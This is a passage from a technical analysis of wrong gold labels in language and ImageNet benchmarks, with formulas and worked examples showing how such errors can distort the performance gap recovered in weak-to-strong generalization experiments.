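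Other questions are broken. In one, Skylar goes back to check whether the stove is off, and the question is what Skylar needed to do before this. The choices are "anxious", "needed to have turned on the toaster" and "good". None of them answers the question, so the gold label is wrong whichever one it is.

The 22.4% is too high as an estimate of wrong gold answers. Palta and colleagues also showed people the whole question with all three answers and asked for the best one, collecting five votes per question and another five if the result was close. The winner matched the gold answer on more than 87% of the questions. Even on the 28 questions where the ratings and the gold answer differed, people who saw all the answers chose the gold one about 71% of the time.

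Fewer than 13% of the gold answers lost a new vote. This doesn't prove that all of those answers are wrong, because the original labels also came from a vote of five people, and there is no particular reason to trust the second panel over the first when the result is close. The new raters all lived in the United States, and some of the questions may have different answers elsewhere.

The 28 questions are still suspect. The researchers read them and found a problem with almost all of them, usually an ambiguous question or an answer that didn't fit. They also read 28 other questions for comparison and found no prominent problem with most of those. GPT-4 matched the gold answer on 54% of the suspect questions and 90% of the rest. People showed a smaller drop, matching it on 71% and 94%. The low scores could also mean that the questions are hard, though hard questions would not normally have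 answers like "good".

### HellaSwag: machine-written wrong answers

HellaSwag has a different source of errors because people did not choose its gold answers. Each item gives the opening of a video description or a WikiHow article and offers four endings. The gold ending comes from the original text. An early GPT model generated the other three, and the makers kept those that a language model scored as plausible but that were supposed to make no sense to people. Human reviewers then checked the items. The gold answer is wrong if one of the generated endings is better than the original.

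*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to review all 10,042 items in the validation set, which most researchers use for testing. For each item, Gemini picked the best ending and listed any others that fit equally well. Its choice differed from the gold label on 1.1% of the items, and it found more than one good ending on 8.0%. Both problems were more common among the video descriptions (1.7% and 11.7%) than among the WikiHow articles (0.9% and 6.2%).

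Two endings can be equally good. In one item, a man is sitting on a roof. In one ending he "is ripping level tiles off", and in another he "starts pulling up roofing on a roof". The other two endings involve a pair of skis and a Rubik's cube.

The 1.1% figure is probably too low. The researchers gave Gemini the gold answer so that the results wouldn't depend on its ability to solve the item, but this would make it more likely to choose that answer. In a human check of 100 items, two people's choices of the best ending matched Gemini's on 89% and 95% of the items, and each other's on 86%. Disagreements of 5% or more are too large for the check to confirm a rate of 1%. The researchers also found judgments about equally good endings so subjective that they left those judgments out of their later analysis.

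A second audit found a much higher share of HellaSwag items with several good endings. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check up to 1,000 items from each of 12 datasets against 19 rules that educators use for writing exam questions. One rule is that a question should have only one right answer, and 18% of the HellaSwag items broke it, more than twice the 8.0% that Gemini found. The best single model in the paper's tests agreed only moderately with human judgments on the 19 rules (a Cohen's kappa of 0.53), so the true figure could easily differ from both estimates.

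Reported error rates are much higher for HellaSwag. Chizhov and colleagues cite a blog post that found errors in 36% of 300 items, and they argue that the real proportion is much higher, but they count every kind of flaw. Gemini flagged bad grammar or typos in at least one wrong ending on 68.6% of the items, and nonsense in the wrong endings on 85.1%. One such ending recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car. The ending is badly written, but the gold label is correct because the ending is wrong.

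Such nonsense makes the gold answer easier to guess. When Chizhov and colleagues removed the opening text and showed models only the endings, an average of 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. All ten models they tested could answer 18% of the items without the opening. A strong student can therefore match many HellaSwag labels by distinguishing human-written endings from machine-written ones, even if it can't infer what happens next.

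### PIQA and OpenBookQA

Each PIQA question is about which of two ways of doing an everyday task would work. Both projects that examined HellaSwag also examined PIQA, but neither estimated how many of its gold answers are wrong. Chizhov and colleagues replaced the gold answer with "none of the above". The model Gemma 3 switched to this option on 24% of the items it had previously answered wrongly, which they take as a hint that the original gold answers might have been bad. The hint is weak, because a model that can't work out the answer might also choose that option.

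Balepur and colleagues compared ten models' average scores on questions that broke at least two writing rules with their scores on the rest. On PIQA, the models averaged 90% on the questions that broke the rules and 93% on the others. The averages were 86% and 92% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The gap was much larger on Social IQa, where the models averaged 79% and 97%. Wrong gold answers could explain part of these gaps, but confusing wording would also lower scores on questions whose gold answers are right.

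Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) checked some of OpenBookQA's gold answers in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. Much as Land and Bikel did, they used the answers of 91 language models to 500 questions to look for questions on which generally better models did no better than worse ones. They then checked the 50 most suspicious questions against public sources such as Wikipedia.

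This is a sensible way to find errors but not to estimate their number. The review covered only 50 of the 500 questions, so it could have identified at most 10% of the set as bad. The method also assumes that one general ability explains most of the scores, so a good question that needs an unusual skill can look like a bad one.

### What is known about each dataset

The table gives the available figures for the 22 datasets. Published audits may exist for the ones marked "not searched".

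| Dataset | Items checked | Who judged | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 110 | Three of the dataset's authors | 4.5% wrong, 5.5% debatable | *BoolQ* |
| BoolQ | About 246 | Five annotators | Majority for the opposite answer on 6.5% | *Do Answers to Boolean Questions Need Explanations?* |
| PAWS | 160 | Two experts, where language models disputed the label | 6.2% wrong | Nahum and colleagues |
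| HellaSwag | 10,042 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.1% wrong, 8.0% with several good answers | Chizhov and colleagues |
| HellaSwag | Up to 1,000 | Language models | 18% with several good answers | Balepur and colleagues |
| Social IQa | 125 | Crowd workers | Gold answer not rated highest on 22.4%; lost a new vote on less than 13% | Palta and colleagues |
| OpenBookQA | The 50 most suspicious of 500 | People using public sources | No overall rate | Truong and colleagues |
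| MultiRC, WiC | Selected examples | The paper's authors | Wrong or debatable labels, no rate | Declerck and colleagues |
| PIQA | Up to 1,000 | Language models | Writing flaws only | Balepur and colleagues |
| ANLI, CoLA, CosmosQA, DREAM, ETHICS (four datasets), MCTACO, QuAIL, QuaRTz, SciQ, SST-2, Twitter Sentiment | | | Not searched | |

Burns and colleagues cite the PAWS paper as the source of Twitter Sentiment, but PAWS is a paraphrase dataset, so the citation is probably a mistake. Before checking the labels, an auditor would have to find out which collection of tweets they used.

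MMLU, a popular set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, is not among the 22 datasets but has had a much larger human audit. Fourteen experts checked 100 questions from each subject, tracing them to their original source where they could. From this audit, *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 6.49% of the whole dataset has errors. That figure includes unclear questions and questions with several right answers or none, so the share with a plainly wrong gold answer is smaller.

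The errors are spread very unevenly across MMLU's subjects. In virology, 57% of the questions had a problem, and about a third had the wrong gold answer. Many of those questions were simple, and the researchers suspect that MMLU's makers introduced errors when extracting them from a textbook's website or files. In one logic question, the gold label marks one formula as correct and another as wrong, although they differ only in a pair of unnecessary brackets. An average error rate of 6% can therefore hide a subject whose labels are nearly useless, and the weak-to-strong datasets could have topics like this too.

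### How the yes/no conversion changes the error rate

These figures are for the datasets as published. Burns and colleagues kept equal numbers of right and wrong answers when they converted the datasets to yes/no items, so a four-option question with one gold answer becomes two items. One pairs the question with the gold answer, labeled "yes", and the other pairs it with one of the other three options, labeled "no". They don't state how they chose that option, so we assume they drew it at random.

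If the gold answer is wrong and one of the other three options is right, the "yes" item is always mislabeled. The "no" item is mislabeled only if the option drawn for it is the right answer, which is a one-in-three chance. On average, 1⅓ of the two items are mislabeled, which is two-thirds of them.

With 1,000 questions and a 6% error rate, 60 questions have a wrong gold answer. They produce 60 false "yes" labels and about 20 false "no" labels, so 80 of the 2,000 items are wrong. The error rate has fallen from 6% to 4%. More generally, if a share *e* of the gold answers is wrong and each question has *k* options, the error rate after conversion is

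*e* × *k* / (2(*k* − 1))

For PIQA, which has two answer options, this equals *e*, because a wrong gold answer mislabels both items. For Social IQa, which has three, it is three-quarters of *e*.

In the four-option example, the remaining errors affect 6% of the "yes" labels but only 2% of the "no" labels, so a student that knew every right answer would appear to say "no" too often. The errors are also clustered, with both items mislabeled in 20 of the 60 bad questions. The usual formula for the uncertainty of an accuracy score treats items as independent, so it would somewhat overstate the precision of the result.

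Other flaws in a question cause different label errors after conversion. If a question has two right answers and the gold label names one of them, the "yes" item is labeled correctly, but the "no" item is mislabeled one time in three. If no answer is right, only the "yes" item is mislabeled.

| Flaw in a four-option question | Average share of its yes/no items that are wrong | Error rate if 6% of questions have the flaw |
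|---|---|---|
| Gold answer wrong, another option right | 2/3 | 4% |
| Two options right, one of them gold | 1/6 | 1% |
| No option right | 1/2 | 3% |

If each HellaSwag item with several good endings has exactly two, Gemini's figures of 1.1% and 8.0% would mean that about 0.7% and 1.3% of the yes/no items are mislabeled, or 2% in total. Replacing the 8.0% with Balepur and colleagues' 18% would raise the 1.3% to 3%. In either case, most of the errors would be good endings labeled "no", all of them machine-written. These are systematic label errors by the definition used earlier, because a model that simply rejected machine-written text would agree with the gold label on every one of them.

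The conversion can also create errors where the original question had none, because it replaces a comparison between answers with a yes/no question about one answer. On Social IQa, the second most plausible answer got an average rating of 2.88, where 3 means "plausible". If the conversion picks such an answer, its label is "no", although a reasonable person who sees only that answer might well say "yes". In the question about Ash's test, the item with "proud" would be labeled "no", although four of the five raters considered that answer very likely and the fifth considered it likely. Palta and colleagues' raters were shown one answer at a time, as models are in a weak-to-strong experiment, so their ratings may be a better guide to these labels than the votes of people who saw all three answers.

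Burns and colleagues converted ANLI, an inference dataset, differently. They merged two of its three original labels, "neutral" and "contradiction", and kept "entailment" separate. If an annotator labeled a neutral item as a contradiction, the merge removes the error, because both labels now mean that the second text doesn't follow from the first. Only confusions between entailment and the other two labels remain.

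Burns and colleagues balanced the classes whenever one class made up more than 55% of a dataset, and this balancing can then raise the error rate again. For example, a dataset might have 900 items, 300 with each label, and 90 label errors. In 40 of the errors, annotators confused neutral with contradiction. In another 30, they chose "entailment" when the second text doesn't follow from the first. In the last 20, the second text does follow, but they chose one of the other two labels.

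| | Original labels | After merging | After balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 900 | 900 | 600 |
| Wrong labels | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| Error rate | 10% | 5.6% | 6.7% |

Merging neutral and contradiction removes the 40 confusions between them. The merged class has 600 items, and balancing drops half of them, including about 10 of the class's 20 errors. All 30 errors in the entailment class remain in the smaller dataset. Balancing also affects the error rate of datasets that had yes/no labels from the start, such as BoolQ, whenever one answer is much more common than the other and the two have different error rates.

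## Label errors in ImageNet and the vision experiments

Burns and colleagues also ran one small weak-to-strong experiment on images. They used ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million for training and 50,000 for validation. They both trained and tested their student models on images from the validation set. At least five teams have rechecked labels in that set.

The weak supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier already trained on ImageNet's training set. The strong models were two networks pretrained with DINO, a method for pretraining on images without labels. Burns and colleagues left these networks unchanged and trained a linear probe on each, a single final layer that predicts the class from the network's features. They trained the probes on 40,000 validation images and tested them on the other 10,000.

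| Strong model | AlexNet | Student | Ceiling | Gap | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 7.1 points | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 18.3 points | 41.5% |

DINO uses no labels, so the vision students can't have seen human answers in pretraining, as models in the language tasks may have. The vision students can learn human labeling mistakes only through AlexNet.

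However, AlexNet, the supervisor, learned from the training set's gold labels, while the ceiling learned from the validation set's. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) warns that the two sets differ, so a definition that fits a class's validation images may not fit its training images. Part of the ceiling's lead could therefore come from having learned how class names are applied in the validation set, which the student could not learn from AlexNet.

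### Later vision experiments

Other teams have repeated the AlexNet experiment and found higher PGRs. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports an average PGR of 74.0% for the ResNet-50 version across five random splits of the validation set, with a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. AlexNet (56.3%) and the ceiling (64.0%) scored almost the same as in the original experiment, so the PGR was higher than the original 57.8% mostly because the student was a little over one percentage point more accurate.

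For the ViT-B/8 version, the same team retrained AlexNet's last layer and tuned the training settings. AlexNet scored 54.9%, the student 66.8% and the ceiling 74.5%, which gives a PGR of about 61%, compared with 41.5% originally. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) also reports a ViT-B/8 student that beat the original student's 64.2%, using a mixture of 100 linear probes trained with a different loss function.

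Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, used a much stronger supervisor, a ResNet-50 that scored 80.4% on the validation set. Their ViT-B student reached 82.5% with their own training method, and the ceiling was 83.5%. They don't report PGR, but these results give about 68%. Plain imitation of the supervisor's outputs gave 82.3%, or a PGR of about 62%. The six-point difference in PGR between the two methods comes from a net difference of 95 images out of 50,000. Volkov and colleagues reject the gold labels of about 6,000 of the 50,000.

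### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet's makers took their classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and used automated searches to collect images for each class. They then showed crowd workers an image with the class it was collected for and asked whether it contained an object of that class. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) traces many of the dataset's systematic errors to this question. The workers saw only the proposed label, without alternatives that might fit better, and were told to ignore any other objects in the image.

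A worker would probably accept a wrong search result if it looked roughly right. One validation image with the gold label "pier" shows a suspension bridge. Another, labeled "Saharan horned viper", shows a sidewinder, an American snake that a non-expert could easily mistake for the viper. Volkov and colleagues settled that case by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Such mistakes are likely to recur, because a search that returns the wrong snake once will tend to do so again, and the workers who check its results will tend to make the same mistake again.

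In some classes, the images differ from what the class name describes. "Tiger cat" contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. The class "ear, spike, capitulum" should contain spikes of any grain, but nearly all of its images show corn. A model can learn what such a class contains in practice, and will then match more gold labels than a model that classifies by the literal meaning of the name.

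Other classes overlap. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook computer", and for "missile" and "projectile missile". It also has separate classes for "bathtub" and "tub", although every bathtub is a tub. In these cases the gold label may be correct, but a model that gives the other correct label is still marked wrong.

The same happens when an image shows several objects. A picture of a desk has the gold label "computer mouse", but Volkov and colleagues found seven more ImageNet classes in it, including the desk, a keyboard and a T-shirt. A student that answers "desk" is marked wrong even though the picture shows a desk. The gold label typically depends on which search found the picture, and often doesn't name the most prominent object.

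ImageNetV2, a later test set, was collected by a process that closely followed the original, and it has similar problems. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of its 10,000 images have wrong labels. They looked at images where two very different models predict the same class and the label differs, so the estimate is rougher than a human count.

### The re-annotations

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) produced the "ReaL" (reassessed) labels for the whole validation set in *Are we done with ImageNet?*. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. Beyer and colleagues started with 19 models and had five experts label 256 images. They then chose six models whose combined suggestions covered more than 97% of the experts' labels. Crowd workers judged the six models' top predictions for the validation images, and an image could end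 up with one label, several or none.

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) covered 20,000 of the images but relied on experts throughout. A panel of three people reviewed every distinct prediction that 70 models made for each image.

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* first collected plausible labels for each of 10,000 images. New annotators then saw all the labels that earlier annotators had often selected, chose one for each distinct object, and marked the main object. This let them compare labels instead of judging each one in isolation. But when two labels fit the same object, they could choose only one, so some of the original labels they passed over may be correct.

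Volkov and colleagues relabeled all 50,000 images from scratch. They trained seven annotators and gave them related classes in groups, such as all the terriers. Before labeling, the annotators looked through each class's images and wrote a definition based on them. They then drew a box around each object that stood out on first viewing, with suggestions from two models on screen. The annotators weren't experts on wildlife, and the models' suggestions may have influenced them. The team is still doing a second round of checks but expects only minor changes.

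Volkov and colleagues also sorted the images in all four sets by whether the original label was rejected, and the table below uses their counts. An original label counts as rejected if it isn't among the new labels or if the image has no valid label. The last column shows how far EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, leads GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model. On the original labels, EVA-02 leads by about 19.5 points in all four sets.

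| Re-annotation | Images | Original label rejected | Several valid labels | EVA-02's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000 | 15.4% | 14.9% | 13.9 points |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 4.5% | 18.3% | 18.1 points |
| *From ImageNet to Image Classification* | 10,000 | 18.0% | 21.6% | 10.9 points |
| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | 12.1% | 33.3% | 13.7 points |

The four teams agree that ImageNet has many bad labels but disagree on how many. Shankar and colleagues' experts rejected less than 5% of the original labels, while the other three teams rejected about 12% to 17% or slightly more. Northcutt and colleagues' estimates span nearly the same range, from about 6% when only flagged images are counted to 20% when unflagged ones are included. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an error. Volkov and colleagues' 12.1% is made up of the 5.5% of images that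 show a single class and have the wrong label, the 2.8% that show several classes but not the one in the gold label, and the 3.8% that show nothing from any ImageNet class. In another 30.6% of images, the gold label is right but other labels are too.

The last column matters most for weak-to-strong experiments because PGR divides by a similar gap, the strong ceiling's lead over the weak supervisor. Correcting the labels shrank the gap between EVA-02 and GPT-5.4 by 1 to 9 points, depending on who corrected them. These two models are not a weak supervisor and its ceiling, so the numbers don't carry over directly, but they show that there is no single standard for corrected labels.

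Corrected labels can also go out of date. Vasudevan and colleagues examined all 676 apparent mistakes made by a large classifier that scored 96.3% on Shankar and colleagues' labels. In 221 cases, none of the earlier 70 models had produced the classifier's answer, so the earlier panel had never considered it. A new panel of five accepted the classifier's answer or rejected the gold label in 140 of those cases. Across all 676 apparent mistakes, the new panel overturned 298 (44%) because the answer was correct or debatable or the original label was bad.

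One image of an unbaked bagel had the gold label "dough", and the model answered "bagel". In another, the panel accepted "taxi cab" for a plain yellow car after identifying a bridge in the background and looking up what taxis look like in that city. People would be unlikely to find such answers without seeing a model's predictions. The remaining 378 mistakes were real, and the panel judged about 41% of them to be obvious.

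Even careful relabeling contains errors. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabeled 625 of the classes before the full project. They then rechecked images where their new labels had replaced the original and GPT-4o's label differed from the new ones. The annotators saw the competing labels without their sources, and in about half of these cases they adopted GPT-4o's label or added it to their own.

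### What one point of accuracy does to PGR

Burns and colleagues' experiment used 10,000 test images, so one percentage point is 100 images. If Volkov and colleagues' rate holds for this test set, about 1,200 images have gold labels that the new annotators would reject. The table shows how the two published PGRs would change if corrected labels raised only one model's score by one point.

| Change in score | PGR with ResNet-50 (7.1-point gap) | PGR with ViT-B/8 (18.3-point gap) |
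|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 42% |
| Student gains 1 point | 72% | 47% |
| Ceiling gains 1 point | 51% | 39% |
| AlexNet gains 1 point | 51% | 38% |

An extra point for the student adds 14 points to PGR with the small gap and 5.5 with the large one. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, where the gap is 3.2 points, it would add about 32. PGR wouldn't change if all three models gained the same amount.

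In ordinary ImageNet tests, switching to new labels raised scores more for models that don't rely on ImageNet's own labels. On Volkov and colleagues' labels, general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 gained 5 to 6 points, while models that rely on ImageNet's labels gained between 0.05 and 1.2. Kisel and colleagues' results include a closer comparison between two classifiers built on DINOv3, a later version of DINO. One compared each image with labeled images from ImageNet's training set and gained 1.4 points from the new labels. The other matched images to class names, without using ImageNet's labels, and gained 4.1. The two networks also differed in size, so the use of ImageNet's labels may not explain the whole difference.

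By analogy, the ceiling in a weak-to-strong experiment should gain little, because it trained on gold labels. The student's gain is harder to predict, because the student did not train on gold labels itself but learned from AlexNet, which did. AlexNet is also far less accurate than any of the classifiers in these comparisons that rely on ImageNet's labels, so its gain is very uncertain. PGR would rise if the student gained clearly more than AlexNet and the ceiling, and could fall if AlexNet gained the most.

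### Re-scoring the experiment

All the PGRs above use the original labels, and apparently nobody has recomputed one on corrected labels. *Relating Misfit to Gain* comes closest, with one analysis that measures the supervisor's and student's losses against the best strong model's predictions instead of the gold labels. It does this to satisfy its theory's assumption that the strong model can represent the right answers exactly. The substitution removes the gold labels from the scoring, but any mistakes the strong model learned from them then count as correct answers.

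Re-scoring the original experiment would take little work. AlexNet, the DINO networks, and Volkov and colleagues' labels are all public, and a linear probe needs only 5 to 20 passes through 40,000 images. The simplest version would train the models exactly as before and score their predictions on the 10,000 test images against both sets of labels, so that any change in PGR could come only from the test labels. AlexNet and DINO were not used to suggest the new labels, which avoids the bias that arises when a model helps to correct the labels used to score it.

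Anyone doing this would have to decide how to treat images with several valid labels. Accepting any of those labels is lenient, though Volkov and colleagues found that models score about as well on images with one valid label as on those with many. Keeping only images with a single valid label is stricter and would leave about 6,300 of the 10,000.

PGR is the same whether we count every answer to images with no valid label as correct, as Kisel and colleagues did, or leave those images out, as Volkov and colleagues did. If these images are a share *n* of the test set and a model's accuracy on the rest is *a*, the first rule gives the model a score of *n* + (1 − *n*)*a* and the second gives it *a*. The first rule therefore multiplies the difference between any two models' scores by (1 − *n*). This factor cancels in PGR, which is a ratio of two such differences.

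The comparison should use more than one random split of the images, because PGR varied by several points between splits even on unchanged labels. Both sets of labels should be compared on the same splits.

A second version could train the ceiling on corrected labels to see how much of its lead depends on the old ones. Correcting AlexNet's training labels would be much harder because the new labels cover only the validation set. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that in one check of the training set, a model's predictions agreed with about 90% of the labels, but no person looked at the other 10%.

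## How wrong gold labels change the recovered-performance estimate

Wrong gold labels can lower every accuracy in a weak-to-strong experiment without changing PGR. Random errors shrink the gaps between the models by the same factor, which cancels when PGR divides one gap by another. But errors can distort PGR when the supervisor, the student and the ceiling match the wrong labels at different rates. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) and *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) give formulas for how label errors affect one model's accuracy and the gap between two models. We derived the PGR formulas below ourselves, and the calculations in the examples are ours unless we name a source.

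### Random errors cancel

Take a yes/no task in which a share *e* of the gold labels is wrong, and a model with true accuracy *A* whose mistakes are independent of the label errors. The model matches the gold label when both are right, on (1 − *e*)*A* of the items, and when both are wrong, on *e*(1 − *A*) of them. Its measured accuracy *M* is the sum:

*M* = (1 − *e*)*A* + *e*(1 − *A*) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*A*

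Suppose 6% of the labels are wrong, which is close to the estimate for PAWS and to Northcutt and colleagues' lower estimate for ImageNet.

| | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 75% | 72.0% |
| Strong student | 88% | 83.4% |
| Strong ceiling | 90% | 85.2% |
| PGR | 0.867 | 0.867 |

The student's lead over the supervisor falls from 13 points to 11.4, and the ceiling's lead falls from 15 to 13.2. Both leads are 88% of their true size because 1 − 2*e* = 0.88.

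Toner and Storkey give this relation for any number of classes. They also trained a network on handwritten digits with 36% of the labels randomly changed. Its measured and true accuracies after each round of training fell almost exactly on the predicted line. Dorner and Hardt find the same factor for the expected gap between two models.

Toner and Storkey prove that the model with the best measured accuracy is guaranteed to be the most accurate, for any data and any set of models, only when label errors are spread evenly over items and classes. Multiple-choice questions converted to yes/no items don't meet this condition. In the earlier example with a 6% error rate, 6% of the "yes" labels and 2% of the "no" labels were wrong. Suppose one model wrongly accepts 20% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 4% of good ones, while another wrongly accepts 4% and wrongly rejects 20%. The label errors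 then lower the first model's score by 2.7 points and the second's by 3.4. This 0.7-point difference matters only if the gap is small.

Choices made with imperfect labels can also turn out better than the theory guarantees. Toner and Storkey used such labels to decide when to stop training neural networks, across ten datasets and six loss functions. In 93% of the combinations, the result was about as good as with clean labels, even though many of the errors weren't evenly spread. Decision trees did much worse. With 42% of the labels changed to one particular wrong class, the tree that scored best on these labels was 18% less accurate than the best one available. The neural network result is reassuring for early stopping, but it comes from comparing versions of one network trained on one set of labels. PGR compares models trained on different labels, which are more likely to differ on the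 mislabeled examples.

### When the models treat wrong labels differently

Let *p* be a model's match rate on wrong labels. On a yes/no task, a model that matches a wrong label has given the wrong answer, and a model that contradicts it has given the right one. Scoring against gold labels therefore adds *ep* in undeserved credit and takes away *e*(1 − *p*) in deserved credit:

*M* = *A* + *e*(2*p* − 1)

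If a model matches half of the wrong labels, it gains as much measured accuracy from them as it loses, so its measured accuracy equals its true accuracy, *A*. If the label errors are independent of the model's errors, the share of wrong labels it matches is *p* = 1 − *A*. Toner and Storkey's more general formula is equivalent for two classes, but uses a covariance between the model's accuracy and the label error rate instead of *p*.

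With the subscripts w, s and c for the weak supervisor, student and ceiling, measured PGR becomes

PGR = [(A_s − A_w) + 2e(p_s − p_w)] / [(A_c − A_w) + 2e(p_c − p_w)]

The next table keeps the true accuracies of 75%, 88% and 90% and the 6% error rate, and changes only which wrong labels the models match.

| Match rate: supervisor, student, ceiling | Measured accuracy: supervisor, student, ceiling | Measured PGR |
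|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.12, 0.10 (independent errors) | 72.0%, 83.4%, 85.2% | 0.867 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.7 | 75.0%, 86.8%, 92.4% | 0.678 |
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 | 75.0%, 90.4%, 90.0% | 1.03 |

In the last row, the student scores higher than the ceiling although it is two points less accurate.

Some rearranging shows what decides the direction. Let *R* be the PGR computed from true accuracies. Then

measured PGR − R = 2e × [p_s − (1 − R)p_w − R p_c] / measured gap

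where the measured gap is the ceiling's measured lead over the supervisor. The terms after p_s are a weighted average of the supervisor's and the ceiling's match rates. Gold labels understate PGR if the student matches wrong labels less often than this average, and overstate it if the student matches them more often. In the second row of the table the average is 0.67 and the student's rate is 0.4, so PGR comes out too low. If all three models match wrong labels equally often, PGR doesn't change at all. Items that are equally confusing for people and for every model are therefore harmless to PGR, even though the errors on them aren't random.

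An underestimate is plausible when the label errors are systematic but too subtle for the supervisor to learn. Annotators might regularly overlook one extra word in a pair of near-identical sentences, as someone did in the PAWS item about David's "twin father". A large model finetuned on many such labels could learn that these pairs count as paraphrases. A small supervisor that can't pick up the pattern would guess, and a student trained on its guesses wouldn't learn the annotators' habit. If the supervisor does learn the habit, the student can learn it too, and the three match rates move closer together. Burns and colleagues saw something like this when they combined the two kinds of error from their SciQ test. They added random errors to the labels of a supervisor whose mistakes the student could reproduce, and the student ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the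 random errors.

An overestimate like the one in the last row requires the student to match wrong labels more often than the ceiling does, even though only the ceiling trained on gold labels. This could happen on questions where a minority of annotators share a popular misconception. The ceiling trains on mostly correct answers to these questions and learns to avoid the misconception. The student's supervisor only guesses at the answers, so the student may fall back on what it learned in pretraining and give the same wrong answers as those annotators. The same pattern could also appear if researchers train the ceiling on cleaner labels than the test set has. Both cases require more special circumstances than an underestimate does, so underestimates are probably more common, though the match rates in these examples are invented.

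### How large the distortion can be

Suppose the student matches wrong labels 20 percentage points less often than the weighted average. The change in PGR then depends on the error rate and the measured gap:

| Wrong labels | 30-point gap | 10-point gap | 3-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.13 |
| 5% | −0.07 | −0.20 | −0.67 |
| 10% | −0.13 | −0.40 | −1.33 |

In Lang and colleagues' two SciQ experiments, the gaps in accuracy between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling were 28.7 and 9.6 points. Even if 5% of the gold labels were wrong, the performance gap recovered (PGR) would change little with the 28.7-point gap, but a PGR of 0.45 could become 0.25 with the 9.6-point gap.

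Much weak-to-strong research compares two ways of training the student with the same supervisor and ceiling, so only the students' scores differ. If one student's true accuracy is higher by ΔA and its rate of matching wrong gold labels is higher by Δp, its measured accuracy is higher by ΔA + 2eΔp, where e is the fraction of gold labels that are wrong. When 5% of the labels are wrong, a method that makes the student match an extra tenth of them raises measured accuracy by one percentage point without raising true accuracy.

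If 5% of the gold labels are wrong, those errors alone can't explain the largest published effects. Burns and colleagues tried an extra training term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On a task with a 20-point gap, that is a gain of 11 points of accuracy. For the wrong labels alone to produce this gain, the two students' match rates would have to differ by 1.1, which is more than the maximum possible difference of 1.

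Wrong gold labels could account for small differences between methods. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best ideas on a production model, it gained half a point, which they considered within the noise. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, the best method lost 0.23 points to weak supervision when tested on a new domain, and the next best lost 1.05. If 5% of those labels were plainly wrong, a difference of 8 percentage points in how often the two methods matched the wrong labels would be enough to create the gap between them.

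### Tasks with many classes

With more than two classes, a model can contradict a wrong label and still be wrong, so *p* alone isn't enough. Let *r* be the share of wrongly labeled items that the model gets right. Gold labels give it credit for *ep* answers that are wrong and deny it credit for *er* that are right:

*M* = *A* + *e*(*p* − *r*)

On a yes/no task, *r* is 1 − *p*, which gives the earlier formula. With more classes, random errors still leave PGR unchanged, but they shrink the gaps less. By Toner and Storkey's formula, a 6% random error rate shrinks the gaps by 12% with two classes but by only about 6% with ImageNet's 1,000, because a model that answers wrongly rarely picks the same class as a wrong label.

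The formula shows how the ImageNet experiment's PGR of 58% could be wrong. The next table uses the measured accuracies that Burns and colleagues published for the ResNet-50 student, along with made-up match rates and an assumed label error rate of 6%.

| | Measured accuracy | Matches the wrong label (*p*) | Gives the true label (*r*) | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6% | 25% | 30% | 56.9% |
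| Student | 60.7% | 20% | 45% | 62.2% |
| Ceiling | 63.7% | 35% | 40% | 64.0% |

The true PGR would then be 75%. None of the three accuracies changes by more than 1.5 points, but the gap between the weak model and the strong ceiling is only about 7 points.

The formula needs another term for images with several valid labels. If *s* is the share of images on which the gold label is valid but the model gives a different valid label, then *M* = *A* + *e*(*p* − *r*) − *s*. Volkov and colleagues counted several valid labels on about a third of ImageNet's validation images, so *s* could easily affect *M* more than *e* does.

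### Wrong labels in the training data

So far the models have been fixed, and only the labels used to score them have been wrong. Label errors in training change the models, and experiments often mix up the two effects. Northcutt and colleagues point out that researchers who study training on wrong labels either add artificial errors to a clean dataset, or use real errors and then measure accuracy on a test set that also has errors.

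Khan and Misri (2026) took the first approach in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. They finetuned a small model that chooses among named options, for example which department should handle a support ticket. They corrupted some of its 2,818 training labels and left the labels of 1,065 test items unchanged. Random errors replaced the right option with a randomly chosen wrong one. "Confusable-pair" errors always replaced it with the wrong option that models trained on clean labels were most likely to choose.

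| Corrupted training labels | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% random | −0.2 points (95% interval −1.7 to +1.4) |
| 20% random | −3.4 points |
| 40% random | −8.7 points |
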